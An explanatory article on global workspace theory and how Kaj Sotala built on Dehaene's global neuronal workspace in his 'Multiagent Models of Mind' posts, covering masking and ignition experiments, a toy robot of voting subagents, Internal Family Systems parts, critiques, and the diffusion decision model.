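# Global workspace theory in Kaj Sotala's Multiagent Models of Mind

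## The theory Sotala started from: Dehaene's global neuronal workspace

Global workspace theory (GWT) is a theory from psychology and neuroscience about why some of what the brain processes is conscious and the rest is not. According to the theory, many specialised processes run side by side outside awareness, and a sight, memory or thought becomes conscious when it becomes available to many of them at once. The theory underlies *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of posts by the researcher Kaj Sotala on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Sotala describes the mind as a collection of interacting parts, which he calls subagents, and treats the global workspace as one of the channels they use to communicate.

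Sotala opened the series on 7 January 2019 with a post titled *Sequence introduction*. The Foundational Research Institute, a group that studied how to reduce suffering in the far future, supported the work. The post criticises the habit of treating a person as a single agent who acts on beliefs to reach goals. Sotala calls this a "leaky abstraction", a programming term for a simplification that fails when the details it hides produce behaviour it does not account for. He thinks this one had caused harm on LessWrong. The forum's founding essays blamed many failures of rationality on cognitive biases, which is a natural explanation if people are single agents, but he thinks learning about biases does not make anyone much more effective.

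Sotala's more detailed model draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation. He covered the neuroscience first to provide some grounding before the speculative posts. On 16 January he published a long summary of *Consciousness and the Brain*, a 2014 book by Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist at the Collège de France.

### From a blackboard to a network of neurons

The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars set out GWT in 1988. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2021 review, presents the theory's founding question as why the stream of consciousness is narrow and serial when the nervous system behind it is enormous, parallel and mostly unconscious. The neuroscientist Christof Koch explains in *Consciousness Might Emerge from a Data Broadcast*, his Scientific American review of Dehaene's book, that Baars took his model from early AI systems in which specialised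 programs all had access to one shared store of information, the "blackboard". In Baars's theory, information becomes conscious when the system broadcasts it from the blackboard to everything else.

Dehaene and his colleagues proposed the global neuronal workspace (GNW) to explain which neurons could do the broadcasting. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) divides the brain into specialised processors and workspace neurons. Most of the cortex, along with the regions beneath it, works as specialised processors, each with short or medium-range connections that bring it only the inputs it needs. The workspace has no single location in the brain. Its neurons send long fibres to many distant areas and receive signals back from them. Sotala's summary adds that the first visual area exchanges signals mainly with its neighbour, whereas higher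 areas of the cortex tend to connect in both directions and in triangles. This network also includes deeper structures that handle attention, action and memory.

Dehaene uses "consciousness" narrowly to mean conscious access, in which information enters awareness in a way that allows a person to report it. He separates this from vigilance, which is being awake, and from attention, which is focusing mental resources on something in particular. Someone can be awake and staring at a screen, waiting for a picture, and still miss it because it flashes by too fast. That person has vigilance and attention but no conscious access to the picture. Dehaene declines to argue about whether access is what philosophers mean by consciousness. Koch, who has worked on a rival theory, thinks this leaves the hard part unexplained. He asks why broadcasting information should give rise to experience when hormones,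 which also carry information throughout the body, do not. Sotala accepts the restriction because conscious access is worth understanding even if the philosophical questions stay open. Access is also the sense that matters for a model of how parts of a mind exchange information.

### Words that people see and words that they miss

Much of Dehaene's evidence comes from masking. A person watches meaningless shapes (the masks) on a screen, and the experimenter replaces them for an instant with a word such as "radio". Sotala reports that when the word is shown for about 40 milliseconds, people typically don't notice even a flicker, and at about 50 milliseconds they see it half the time.

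Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) measured that threshold closely in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. They flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and then, between 16 and 100 milliseconds after it had appeared, showed a mask of letters around where it had been. Participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated its visibility on a sliding scale. Most ratings fell near the two ends of the scale, and the share of "seen" trials jumped when the delay before the mask grew from 33 to 66 milliseconds. The average threshold was 43.9 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10.5, which puts some people's threshold below 40, so Sotala's "nobody" is a little too strong. The threshold also refers to the delay before the mask, since the digit was shown for 16 milliseconds in every trial.

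Unseen words and numbers still affect people. Researchers detect these effects by priming, in which they flash a hidden item, show a visible one straight afterwards, and time the response to the visible one. In one experiment, people say whether a visible number is larger or smaller than 5, and they answer faster if the hidden number was on the same side of 5. The effect persists when the hidden number is a written word ("four") and the visible one is a digit, and it weakens as the two numbers get further apart, so the brain must have extracted something like a magnitude from a number the person never saw. In another experiment, people decide whether "piano" names an object or an animal, and a hidden "chair" speeds them up while a hidden "cat" slows them down.

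Sotala also cites a simpler result, in which a hidden "range" speeds up the response to "RANGE" while a hidden "anger", made of the same letters, does not. He takes this as a sign that the brain has parsed the word's meaning. The effect could equally come from recognising a familiar string of letters regardless of case, so the number and category experiments are stronger evidence that the brain processes meaning.

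### Ignition

If the brain can process the meaning of a word that a person doesn't consciously see, something more must happen when the person does see it. Dehaene calls this ignition, and he and Changeux built a computer simulation to show how it could arise. They first simulated a single column of cortex connected to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. The column responded only while a stimulus lasted. When they joined several columns into four levels, with long-distance connections running up and down between them, the network had a threshold for ignition.

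A very short stimulus sends a pulse of activity upward through the levels, and the pulse dies away. If the stimulus lasts beyond a critical duration, the higher levels become active enough to send signals back down to the levels that excited them. The lower levels then fire more strongly and excite the higher ones again. The levels quickly settle into a shared pattern that sustains itself for 200 to 300 milliseconds, even when the stimulus was much shorter. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a 2021 review, describes how inhibition silences the workspace neurons that do not carry the winning content, which prevents several ignitions at once. Sotala compares the process to applause, where a few people's clapping either dies out or spreads through the whole hall, and everyone keeps clapping because everyone else does.

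Dehaene reports a similar pattern in real brains, from experiments in which he flashed words for 43 milliseconds. An unseen word produced clear activity in the first visual area, but the activity faded as it moved forward through the cortex. When people saw the word, the signal grew as it travelled and reached many regions of the parietal and frontal lobes, and activity in distant areas rose and fell together. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, found the same contrast using electrodes inside the skulls of ten patients. Masked words set off activity in several areas, mostly in the first 300 milliseconds, but only unmasked words produced coherent activity over long distances.

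However, masked and unmasked words are different stimuli, so part of the difference in brain activity may have nothing to do with awareness. De Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, call such designs "weak" and contrast them with "strong" ones, in which the display stays the same and only the person's experience varies. Del Cul and colleagues included a strong comparison. They measured the brain's electrical activity at a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds and compared trials on which people saw the digit with trials on which they missed it. They also looked for activity that jumped at the same delays as the visibility reports did. Both tests pointed to activity that began more than 270 milliseconds after the digit and spread over frontal, parietal and temporal regions.

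This finding bears on a long-running dispute among theorists of consciousness. The book review *Hakwan Lau, In Consciousness We Trust* sorts them into a global camp, which includes Baars and Dehaene, and a local camp, which holds that certain activity in the sensory areas at the back of the brain is enough for conscious perception. The global camp predicts late and widespread activity, but such activity is still only a correlate of conscious perception. De Graaf and Sack point out that activity which always accompanies an experience may be a precondition of it or a consequence of it, such as storing what one saw or preparing to report it.

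Dehaene's answer is to interfere with the brain directly. A magnetic pulse over the back of the head can make people see a flash of light that is not there. In an experiment that de Graaf and Sack describe, researchers set the pulse to a strength at which people saw the flash about half the time. When they saw it, extra activity ran from the back of the brain to the front, starting 160 milliseconds after the pulse. Dehaene takes the early start as a sign that the pulse skipped the first stages of vision, saving about a tenth of a second. The experiment shows that people can have a visual sensation without light entering the eye, but it does not settle whether the frontal activity causes the sensation or results from it.

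In another experiment, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh (2001) aimed a pulse at an area that handles visual motion, which made people see a moving flash, and then aimed a second, weaker pulse at the early visual cortex. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (Tapia and Beck, 2014) reports that people's awareness of the motion weakened or vanished if the second pulse came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the first, with the strongest effect at 25 milliseconds. Stimulating the early visual cortex before the motion area had no effect.

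In Sotala's summary, the second pulse keeps the signal out of the workspace. Tapia and Beck describe a more local effect, in which the pulse blocks feedback from the motion area to the early visual cortex, both towards the back of the brain. *Behavior in Oblivion*, a 2012 review of unconscious priming, counts the experiment as possible support for the local camp. The result is good evidence that seeing motion depends on signals travelling backwards as well as forwards, which Dehaene's theory requires. But it gives no reason to prefer his theory to a rival that requires only that feedback.

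### One item at a time

Dehaene holds that the workspace can process only one item at a time. His main evidence is the attentional blink. People watch a rapid stream of digits and try to remember the few letters hidden among them. They usually catch the first letter but often miss another that follows within roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds (*The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*, 2024). Some are surprised to hear that the second letter was there.

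Dehaene explains the blink by ignition. The first letter enters the workspace, and the networks that control attention keep it active while memory stores it. The next letter passes through the early visual areas, but its signal doesn't become strong enough to displace the first letter and has faded by the time the workspace is free. Sometimes the signal survives in an unconscious buffer and enters the workspace late, and then people believe the letter appeared later than it did. Recordings by Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene (2005) fit this explanation. *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* reports that even when people noticed a target during the blink, the late brain wave it evoked was more spread out in time than the first target's, as one would expect if the target had to wait.

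There are other explanations of the blink, and one finding doesn't fit Dehaene's well. A reader of Sotala's summary noticed that in the book's data, people still saw the second letter about 75 per cent of the time when it came only 100 milliseconds after the first, when the workspace should be busiest. Sotala guessed that a second letter arriving that soon overwrites the first before the workspace has locked on to it. If so, people who see the second letter at that speed should often miss the first, but Sotala offers no data on whether they do. Koch puts the capacity of the workspace at "one or a few items", which is probably safer than a strict limit of one, because the blink shows only that taking in one thing interferes with taking in the next for a few tenths of a second.

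Another reader questioned how consciousness could hold only one thing at a time. Working memory, the small store of things a person holds ready for use, is supposed to contain five to seven items. People can also compare two colours, and they seem to see a whole picture at once.

Sotala replied that Dehaene's items are chunks, which can bundle several elements together, and that working memory may consist of several stores attached to the workspace. Each store would hold an item that fades quickly unless the store replays it through the workspace. Consciousness would then hold one chunk at a time while cycling rapidly through several. He cited evidence that people remember fewer words or digits when the words have more syllables, and that native speakers of Chinese, whose names for digits are short, can hold more digits than native speakers of English. One would expect both results if a person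 has to rehearse each item before it fades.

The reply works well for lists of words but less well for pictures, and Sotala admitted that the sense of seeing a whole scene confused him too. He suggested that this sense is partly an illusion, since people in change blindness experiments overlook large changes to a scene in front of them. He also suggested an explanation from *The Mind Illuminated*, a meditation manual that distinguishes moments of attention, which isolate a few objects, from moments of peripheral awareness, which take in many objects with little processing. This explanation relaxes the one-item limit, because a moment of peripheral awareness is conscious and includes many objects.

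It is also unclear what an item contains. Dehaene writes that when someone looks at the *Mona Lisa*, the workspace holds the hands and the smile together with memories of Leonardo and an interpretation, "a seductive Italian woman". The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the linguist Ray Jackendoff deny that anyone experiences general concepts. In their view, a person sees a particular chair from a particular angle, not the general concept of a chair. Sotala found that looking at his laptop did not bring the thought "that's my laptop" to mind unless he asked for it. He suggested, as wild speculation, that the workspace might carry only a kind of pointer, which prompts each brain system to unconsciously retrieve its own information about laptops. If so, much of the communication between brain systems would happen outside consciousness. In the same discussion, Sotala agreed that treating the contents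 of the workspace and the contents of consciousness as strictly identical was too strong.

### What Dehaene thinks consciousness is for

Dehaene attributes four functions to consciousness. It selects one interpretation of the world for a person to act on. It keeps information available after the stimulus has gone, long enough to connect it with later events or commit it to memory. It lets the brain chain several operations together, as when multiplying 12 by 13 mentally. And it lets people put their thoughts into words to share them with others.

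Sotala builds most directly on Dehaene's account of how the brain settles on one interpretation of what it senses. In this account, unconscious systems constantly weigh hypotheses about what the senses are picking up and assign each a probability, but a person never experiences this range of possibilities. When Sotala looks at his desk, he sees a cup of tea because an unconscious process has already picked the cup as the most likely explanation of the light reaching his eyes. People can notice this selection when they look at a deliberately ambiguous picture, which seems to flip from one interpretation to another. Dehaene reports that the time people spend seeing each interpretation matches its probability, so they see one with a 30 per cent chance of being right for about 30 per cent of the viewing time.

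Dehaene compares the global neuronal workspace to the FBI briefing the President. Thousands of agents collect reports and analysts develop competing theories. The President couldn't use all of that material, so the bureau has to agree internally on a summary, which the President then acts on.

Sotala found the experiments behind this part of the book more speculative than the rest, and the argument left him unsatisfied. Some of Dehaene's own examples show that hidden cues can steer a person's choices, so Sotala asked why a decision would need consciousness at all. He answers partly that unconscious influences on behaviour are weak. He then adds an idea from a theory called PRISM, that consciousness is where the brain resolves conflicting plans for moving the body. The laboratory tasks were simple enough for one motivational system to handle alone, but someone carrying a cup of tea that is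 too hot wants both to drop it and to get it to the table. These urges may come from quite different systems, neither of which can decide for both.

Sotala extends the comparison. The FBI doesn't need to involve the President while it keeps to its own business, but if the heads of the FBI and the CIA disagree about a matter that concerns both agencies, they have to bring it into the open. The brain has no president to settle the dispute. In Sotala's version, the heads of all the other agencies also join the meeting, and they argue until they agree on what to do.

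## From brain processes to subagents that vote, January to March 2019

If the agencies in Sotala's meeting have no president, something else has to determine which proposal wins. Sotala gave his first answer in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, posted on 26 January 2019, ten days after the book summary. Internal Family Systems (IFS) is a school of psychotherapy, developed by Richard Schwartz, that treats the mind as a set of parts, some of which keep painful memories out of awareness. Sotala had twice looked IFS up and dismissed it as nonsense before he tried it and found it helped him. In the post, he tries to show that a machine built from existing ideas in neuroscience and machine learning would end up with much the same parts.

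From Dehaene he takes the workspace, its limit of one chunk at a time, and the principle that when a mental object becomes conscious, many brain systems synchronise their processing around it. ("Mental object" is Sotala's term for whatever occupies the workspace, such as a sight, a memory or an intention.)

By March he was using "subagent" for these brain systems, for the parts in IFS and for the "subminds" in *The Mind Illuminated*. In the new wording, subagents compete to put mental objects into the workspace, and whatever one puts there becomes material for the others. Unlike a process that recognises written words, a subagent also works towards an outcome and learns which mental objects help bring it about. Dehaene's experiments didn't test this addition.

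### A robot that avoids catastrophes

Sotala's robot learns by trial and error, which is dangerous outside a simulation because the robot may wreck itself, or narrowly escape an accident and then forget about it. Lipton and colleagues (2016) had proposed a permanent memory of "danger states", situations that had led to catastrophe. The learner uses this memory to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to lead to catastrophe.

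Lipton and colleagues assumed that someone could label the catastrophes in advance. Sotala instead gives his robot sensors for damage and low battery. When their distress signals pass a threshold, the robot stops everything else to escape, and it stores a memory of the situation and what came before it. Later it replays the memory in its workspace to train the fear model. The fear model then sends fear into the workspace whenever the robot sees or imagines something that resembles the catastrophe.

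By the time a fear model reacts, the danger may already be close. Sotala therefore pairs each fear model with a manager, a subagent that learns which situations trigger the fear model and steers the robot away from them in advance. In his example, protesters against technological unemployment attack the robot. The fear model learns to recognise the signs they wear, and the manager learns to keep the robot away from their headquarters. Sotala adapted the idea from Saunders and colleagues (2017), who trained a "blocker" to predict which actions a human overseer would forbid and to stop a learning system from taking them. If the fear model still goes off, subagents called firefighters try to get the robot out of the situation as fast as possible.

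The robot also has a default planner, which proposes whatever has the highest expected reward but has few votes. A self-narrative agent observes what the robot does and records it as the work of one individual ("I, Robby the Robot, made breakfast").

The names "manager" and "firefighter" come from IFS, and the fear model with its stored memories corresponds to what IFS calls an exile, a part that holds a memory the person could not handle at the time. IFS says the mind splits off exiles to protect itself from damage, but Sotala thinks they exist so that a person does not forget a dangerous situation. Schwartz told Kseib (2021), in *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, that people are born with their parts and that trauma only forces those parts into harmful roles. The robot reproduces the roles that IFS describes but not their origin, because it creates its fear models and their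 managers in response to catastrophes.

### How the vote works

At each time step, subagents submit mental objects to the workspace, each backed by some number of votes. Subagents that submit the same object pool their votes. The system draws one object at random, and each object's chance of being drawn equals its share of the votes. If the drawn object is an intention to act and stays in the workspace for several time steps, the motor system carries out the action.

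The numbers in this example are invented, since Sotala gives none. Suppose an action needs three steps in a row, each chosen by a draw, and the votes don't change between draws. The robot is standing near a stove. The planner casts 2 votes for "cook dinner", and a curiosity-driven subagent casts 3 for "poke the stove". The chance that all three draws produce dinner is 0.4³, or 0.064, and the chance that all three produce poking is 0.6³, or 0.216. If a manager that guards against burns then adds 5 votes for dinner, dinner has 7 of the 10 votes. Its chance rises to 0.343, and the chance of poking falls to 0.027, an eighth of what it was.

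The manager's task is unrelated to dinner, and it has no access to the planner or the curious subagent, because subagents receive only what reaches the workspace. It learns only that poking comes up less often when it votes for dinner, and Sotala calls the result an alliance.

However, an alliance helps only over repeated draws. On any single draw, the manager's 5 votes cut poking's share to 3 out of 10 whatever they support, so the manager could just as well vote for looking out of the window. Suppose instead that the draws continue until some intention has come up three times in a row, and the robot then acts on it.

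| Manager's 5 votes | Three dinner draws in a row | Three poking draws in a row | Robot pokes the stove before doing anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cast | 0.064 | 0.216 | 73% |
| For cooking dinner | 0.343 | 0.027 | 11% |
| For looking out of the window | 0.008 | 0.027 | 20% |

Votes for dinner work best because they add to the votes dinner already has, so the robot usually starts cooking before a run of poking can occur.

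A subagent can also block an action without proposing a better one, since any other object that enters the workspace breaks the run. Even with 60 per cent of the votes, poking has only about a 22 per cent chance of filling three given draws. Sotala compares this blocking to the idea that consciousness gives people a last chance to veto actions that began unconsciously.

Sotala uses the subagents' limited view of each other to explain why a mind like this would see itself as a single agent. The self-narrative agent receives information about the intention to cook and then the cooking, but not about the votes, so it records that Robby decided to make dinner. If a manager blocks a task by voting for whatever distraction is available, the robot notices only that it has lost interest or keeps forgetting, and the narrative becomes "Robby the Robot is forgetful sometimes". The planner may try one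 trick after another to get the robot started without representing what is blocking it. Sotala suspects that much human procrastination works like this.

The design has a serious flaw, which Sotala thinks people share. Managers and firefighters learn to keep the fear model quiet, whether or not this keeps the robot safe. A manager may stop the robot from even thinking about the protesters' headquarters. A firefighter may suppress the fear of the stove by fixing the robot's attention on pictures of "beautiful naked robots", until the fear of never making breakfast drives it back to the stove.

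Sotala presents this as a toy model and does not claim that human brains match its details. The lottery resembles Dehaene's account of ambiguous pictures, in which each interpretation gets viewing time in proportion to its probability. But those interpretations are guesses about the world whose strength comes from evidence, while Sotala's votes also reflect what a subagent has at stake. Experiments on ambiguous pictures do not show that goals compete for consciousness in the same way.

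### Blending and introspective awareness

IFS therapists call it "blending" when a part's thoughts and feelings enter awareness directly, so that the person takes them for their own thoughts or for plain facts. Someone angry with a friend, for example, may simply see the friend as a horrible person. One IFS remedy is to picture the part as a separate figure. Sotala thinks of this as routing the subagent's output through the visual system until "you see a talking fox or whatever", which the brain's machinery for dealing with other people can then respond to.

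In *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*, published on 2 March, he argues that meditation achieves something similar by labelling thoughts as thoughts. If the robot's workspace contains "It's raining outside", the other subagents receive this as a fact. If it instead contains "Sensor 62 is reporting that it's raining outside", the named source allows a subagent that stores information about sensors to respond that sensor 62 is reliable 38 per cent of the time. A third subagent can then combine the two messages into a 38 per cent probability of rain. (The arithmetic works only if "reliable" means that 38 per cent of the sensor's reports of rain are true.)

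The same applies to the thought "I am a bad person". If the workspace contains "a moment ago there was the thought that I am a bad person", other subagents can treat the thought as possibly wrong. *The Mind Illuminated* calls these summaries of recent mental activity introspective awareness, and Sotala has a dedicated subagent produce them. Blending therefore comes in degrees. When the summaries cover only some of the angry thoughts, the person knows that the anger may be unfair but still snaps at the friend.

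Sotala uses the same subagent to answer Susan Blackmore, who denies that there is a stream of consciousness. Blackmore had her students ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" as often as they could every day. They always seemed to be conscious when they asked, but they became less and less sure that they had been conscious the moment before. She concludes that nothing in the brain is either in or out of consciousness, and that people invent a story about a stream whenever they check for one. If she is right, Sotala's subagents can't be competing to get their content into consciousness.

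Sotala agrees that people partly construct the answer on the spot. But he thinks a person can be aware of something without being aware of having been aware of it. The robot's workspace might contain "It's raining outside" at one step and "Battery low" at the next, and unless some subagent stores the first item, the robot keeps no record of it. On walks, Sotala began checking what had been in his mind a second earlier, and he found that he had been forgetting about 95 per cent of his thoughts.

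He explains change blindness in the same way. People do see the original detail but don't remember seeing it, so they have nothing to compare the new one with. In January, he had attributed the failure to perception rather than memory.

This reply shows only that Blackmore's observations are compatible with a stream of consciousness, not that the stream exists. As evidence that it does, Sotala relies on Dehaene's experiments, in which people report what they saw immediately after seeing it, whereas Blackmore's doubt is about the moments when nobody asks for a report.

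### Bids for action

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, published on 25 March, Sotala turned to how brains choose between actions. He drew on work by Redgrave (2007) and McHaffie (2005) on the basal ganglia, deep brain structures closely involved in selecting actions. In their model, many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against a course of action. The basal ganglia send back signals that inhibit the losing systems until one action is dominant enough for the body to carry out.

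Sotala gives the example of a person eating in Jurassic Park. While the person eats, the hunger system's winning bids inhibit the threat system. When two velociraptors charge in through the window, the threat system bids far more strongly and inhibits the hunger system instead, and the person jumps up and runs.

This differs from the January model. In the lottery, a subagent with 2 votes out of 5 sometimes wins, whereas in the basal ganglia model the feedback strengthens whichever bid is ahead. The January robot also acts only on intentions that stay in consciousness for several steps, but Sotala describes people checking their phones automatically, without remembering that they had planned to do something else. He connects the two models by treating a habit as a subagent that responds to boredom in the workspace with an intention to look at the phone. This leaves open whether such an intention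 has to be conscious and, if so, for how long.

Sotala uses the model to explain akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. He thinks he has more ideas when he lets his mind wander than when he looks at his phone, yet he looks at his phone. In his view, some of his subsystems have concluded that he should stop, but others, with a long record of finding interesting things on the phone, have not, so it is misleading to say that he knows he should. Each subsystem's bid reflects both how likely an action is to be the best one and how much that subsystem's concern matters at the moment, so together the bids approximate an expected utility calculation. Managers and firefighters, which IFS calls protectors, make especially strong bids because they guard against outcomes that the mind has marked as catastrophic.

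Protectors can also accumulate. Sotala imagines Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people is unsafe and therefore says yes to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, so he develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask for things. That isn't enough, and a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not keeping his promises. Each new protector fixes a problem that the previous one caused, and Sotala thinks the result works tolerably well for most people.

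A subagent cannot directly switch another one off. Sotala quotes an example from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, in which Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem and kept himself going by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. In Minsky's terms, his agency for work had used anger to stop sleep. Direct control would be too dangerous, because a creature that could switch off hunger or pain at will would soon die, so the agency had to use a fantasy instead.

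This account risks being circular, since one can describe any failure to act as the dissent of some subagent. Sotala reduces the risk by predicting that change should be hard when direct experience has rewarded the old behaviour but the case for the new one comes from reading studies, when the new rewards are distant, or when the old habit occasionally brings a very large reward. However, a single learner uncertain about rewards would behave in much the same way.

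The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander came close to that simpler version in March 2021, in *Toward a Bayesian Theory of Willpower*. He began with the same picture of brain regions bidding for control, but treated the bids as evidence. A region that detects a predator has very strong evidence that fleeing is best, and the basal ganglia weigh this against the evidence for other actions. In a struggle of willpower, reasoned evidence for doing homework competes with learned evidence that games are more fun. Alexander thought this explained why many alcoholics stop drinking only after they hit bottom, when the evidence against alcohol has become overwhelming.

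Sotala commented that he wasn't sure Alexander's theory differed from his own. Alexander spoke only of probability, but "the best thing to do" already implies some measure of value. Sotala had not considered Alexander's suggestion that dopamine represents the strength of a bid, and he saw no difficulty in adding it. Another commenter noted that an internal market can compute a Bayesian estimate, so the two descriptions may be compatible. This agreement only weakly supports the idea of subagents, because both writers started from the same model of the basal ganglia and Alexander's version works without giving the bidders their own goals.

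### Whether the subagents explain anything

Sotala takes only the workspace from Dehaene. The fear model and the blocking of actions come from machine learning, the roles of exile, manager and firefighter from Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy, and introspective awareness from a meditation manual. The voting rule is Sotala's own. The evidence for the workspace therefore does not support the claim that its contributors behave like agents, and Sotala noted in 2019 that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for IFS.

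PJ Eby, who helps clients change their emotional reactions, attacked that claim in an exchange with Sotala in October 2019. Eby argued that a good explanation breaks a complicated thing into simpler ones, and that dividing a person into many little people doesn't do this. He described the same behaviour without referring to parts. In his account, some experiences are so painful that people never want to repeat them. Anything that keeps such an experience out of mind brings relief, so people learn to do it again. The result may be denial, distraction or a long-term plan to be so perfect that nobody ever rejects them.

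Eby instead proposed that the brain has a few built-in capacities, such as punishing, protesting and signalling distress, and that experience teaches it what should trigger each one. He compared these capacities to muscles. A person can learn to stop criticising themselves, but the capacity to criticise remains and cannot learn to do anything else. He also warned that talk of agents makes people expect too much intelligence from simple rules. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat "wants" the house at a certain temperature will be confused when a hot teapot underneath it turns the heating off.

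Sotala replied that his subagents had always been closer to simple learning systems than to little people. They send objects to consciousness and adjust according to the results. He counts anything as an agent if describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful, and he accepts that this includes a thermostat. He compared the mind to a parliament, which one can treat as a single agent that passes laws, although predicting its votes requires knowing how the members make deals. He also argued that IFS predicts a particular conflict between firefighters, which stop pain regardless of the social consequences, and managers, which fear that loss of control. Eby answered that ordinary reinforcement already produces such contradictions, since relief is immediate and the consequences come later.

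The robot post mostly avoids the objection that subagents are little people, because Sotala specifies what each one detects and how it responds. But he also granted that a purely mechanical description of an alliance makes the same predictions, so "subagent" is a convenient way of thinking about the mechanism. Sotala and Eby disagreed more substantially about whether the brain builds a new protector for each fear, as the robot does, or attaches new triggers to capacities it already has. Both argued mostly from their experience of what therapy does, which does not settle the question.

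Sotala later moved closer to Eby's description. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), he says parts are more than a metaphor but not "full-blown subminds". He calls them clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, according to both innate and learned rules.

Sotala uses an example from an IFS book in which a client has a "confuser" part that distracts them from unpleasant thoughts. On Sotala's reading, the client once happened to become confused while feeling uncomfortable, the confusion pushed the discomfort out of the workspace, and a learning process reinforced that response. When the therapist asks the client to talk to the confuser, the learned prediction that confusion brings relief enters the workspace. Other systems with information about better ways to get relief can then alter the rule, although Sotala says he doesn't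 fully understand how. He still recommends treating a part like a person, because he thinks the therapy works better that way. When a reader asked a year later whether his views had changed, he replied that his model had become more detailed but he still agreed with the general picture.

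## How the next thought is chosen, August and September 2019

In Sotala's January model, subagents vote, but he didn't explain how a brain could count the votes. He proposed a mechanism on 6 August 2019 in *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots*. The post builds on Dehaene's claim that people need consciousness to carry out several mental operations in sequence. Some mechanism has to pick each operation, and Sotala thought it could also pick thoughts in general.

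### Arithmetic with unseen digits

To test the claim, Sackur and Dehaene asked people to add two to a digit, or subtract two from it, and then compare the result with five (*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, 2009). In one version, described in the slides for Dehaene's 2006 lecture *Putting neurons in culture*, they flashed a 2, 4, 6 or 8 and masked it just enough that people could not consciously see it. People then had to name the digit, add two to it, compare it with five, or add two and compare the result with five. They did better than chance on each single operation but not on the two in sequence.

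A person guessing at random would name the digit correctly one time in four and get the comparison right one time in two. In his summary of Dehaene's book, Sotala gives a success rate of about half. That is well above chance for naming the digit but only at chance for the comparison, so the figure can't apply to every task.

In the two-step task, a person who skips the addition still gets the right answer if the digit is 2, because 2 and the sum, 4, are both smaller than five. Only trials with the digit 4 show whether the person did the addition, because 4 is smaller than five and the sum, 6, is larger. Dehaene's slides give the two-step result for trials in which the digit and the sum call for different answers.

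Sackur and Dehaene found that even when people can see the digit, they start the comparison before they finish the addition, and at first they compare the original digit instead of the sum. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) found that people respond more slowly and less consistently when the second task depends on the first than when the two are independent.

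*How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (2011) offers another explanation for the failure with unseen digits. The brain may use the same chain of processing whether or not a person sees the digit, but an unseen digit may supply too little evidence for the first operation to reach its threshold, so nothing passes to the second. People could presumably still beat chance on a single operation, because a forced guess can draw on evidence below the threshold. If this is right, the experiment shows that chaining needs a strong signal, but not that consciousness plays a part. Dehaene can reply that strong signals are the ones that ignite the workspace, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

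*Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers*, a 2024 study, also reports that people can combine the meanings of two numbers they did not consciously see. But combining two numbers can take just one operation, so the result does not show unconscious chaining.

Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill (2020) showed in *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* that a workspace is sufficient for chaining, though some other arrangement might also work. Their simulated neurons can add two to a digit and then compare the result with five. Information outside the model's workspace has only brief, local effects, while information inside it lasts long enough to reach one processor and then the next.

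### Production rules and the diffusion model

For the chaining itself, Dehaene and his colleagues turned to production systems, a kind of AI program made of if-then rules. Each production rule fires when certain items are in working memory, and then changes them. One rule might find "10 × 12" and replace it with "120". Psychologists had already built models of human thought on this principle, including ACT-R and Soar. Sotala also mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described consciousness in 1991 as a virtual Turing machine. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's imaginary device that computes by reading and rewriting one symbol at a time.)

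Several rules may match the contents of memory at once, so the brain needs a way to choose between them. Dehaene's group took theirs from the diffusion decision model, which psychologists use to explain how people make simple choices. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold. The standard equation is

dx = v dt + s dW

where x is the balance of evidence, dt is a short slice of time, and dW is a random nudge whose typical size s sets. The model has four parameters:

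- The drift rate, v, is the average evidence gained per unit of time.
- The threshold, a, is the level at which the person chooses the first option. They choose the second if x falls to 0.
- The starting point, z, lies nearer to one option if the person is biased towards it.
- The non-decision time covers everything else in the response, such as seeing the stimulus and moving a finger.

Researchers usually fix s, since it only sets the scale for the other quantities. The equation explains why people trade speed for accuracy. If v and s are both 1 and the person starts halfway between the options, raising a from 2 to 4 cuts errors from 12 per cent to 2 per cent, but the average decision takes about two and a half times as long. People seem to raise their thresholds after making a mistake, or after hearing that they are doing worse than others.

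In the classic test, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots, only some of which move in the same direction, and looks towards a target to report that direction. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes how neurons in LIP, a part of the parietal cortex, fire faster and faster as the monkey watches. The rise is steeper when more of the dots move together. The monkey moves its eyes when the firing reaches a fixed level, which is the same for easy and hard displays.

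A person choosing a snack also takes time, although looking at the snack for longer reveals nothing new. Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), whose work Sotala draws on, suggest that the evidence comes from memory. Someone deciding between an apple and a chocolate bar recalls how each tasted, how they felt afterwards, and perhaps their grandmother's apple pie. These memories are stored in different parts of the brain and must take turns using a few "pipes" to the accumulators (the neurons that add up the evidence), which would explain the delay.

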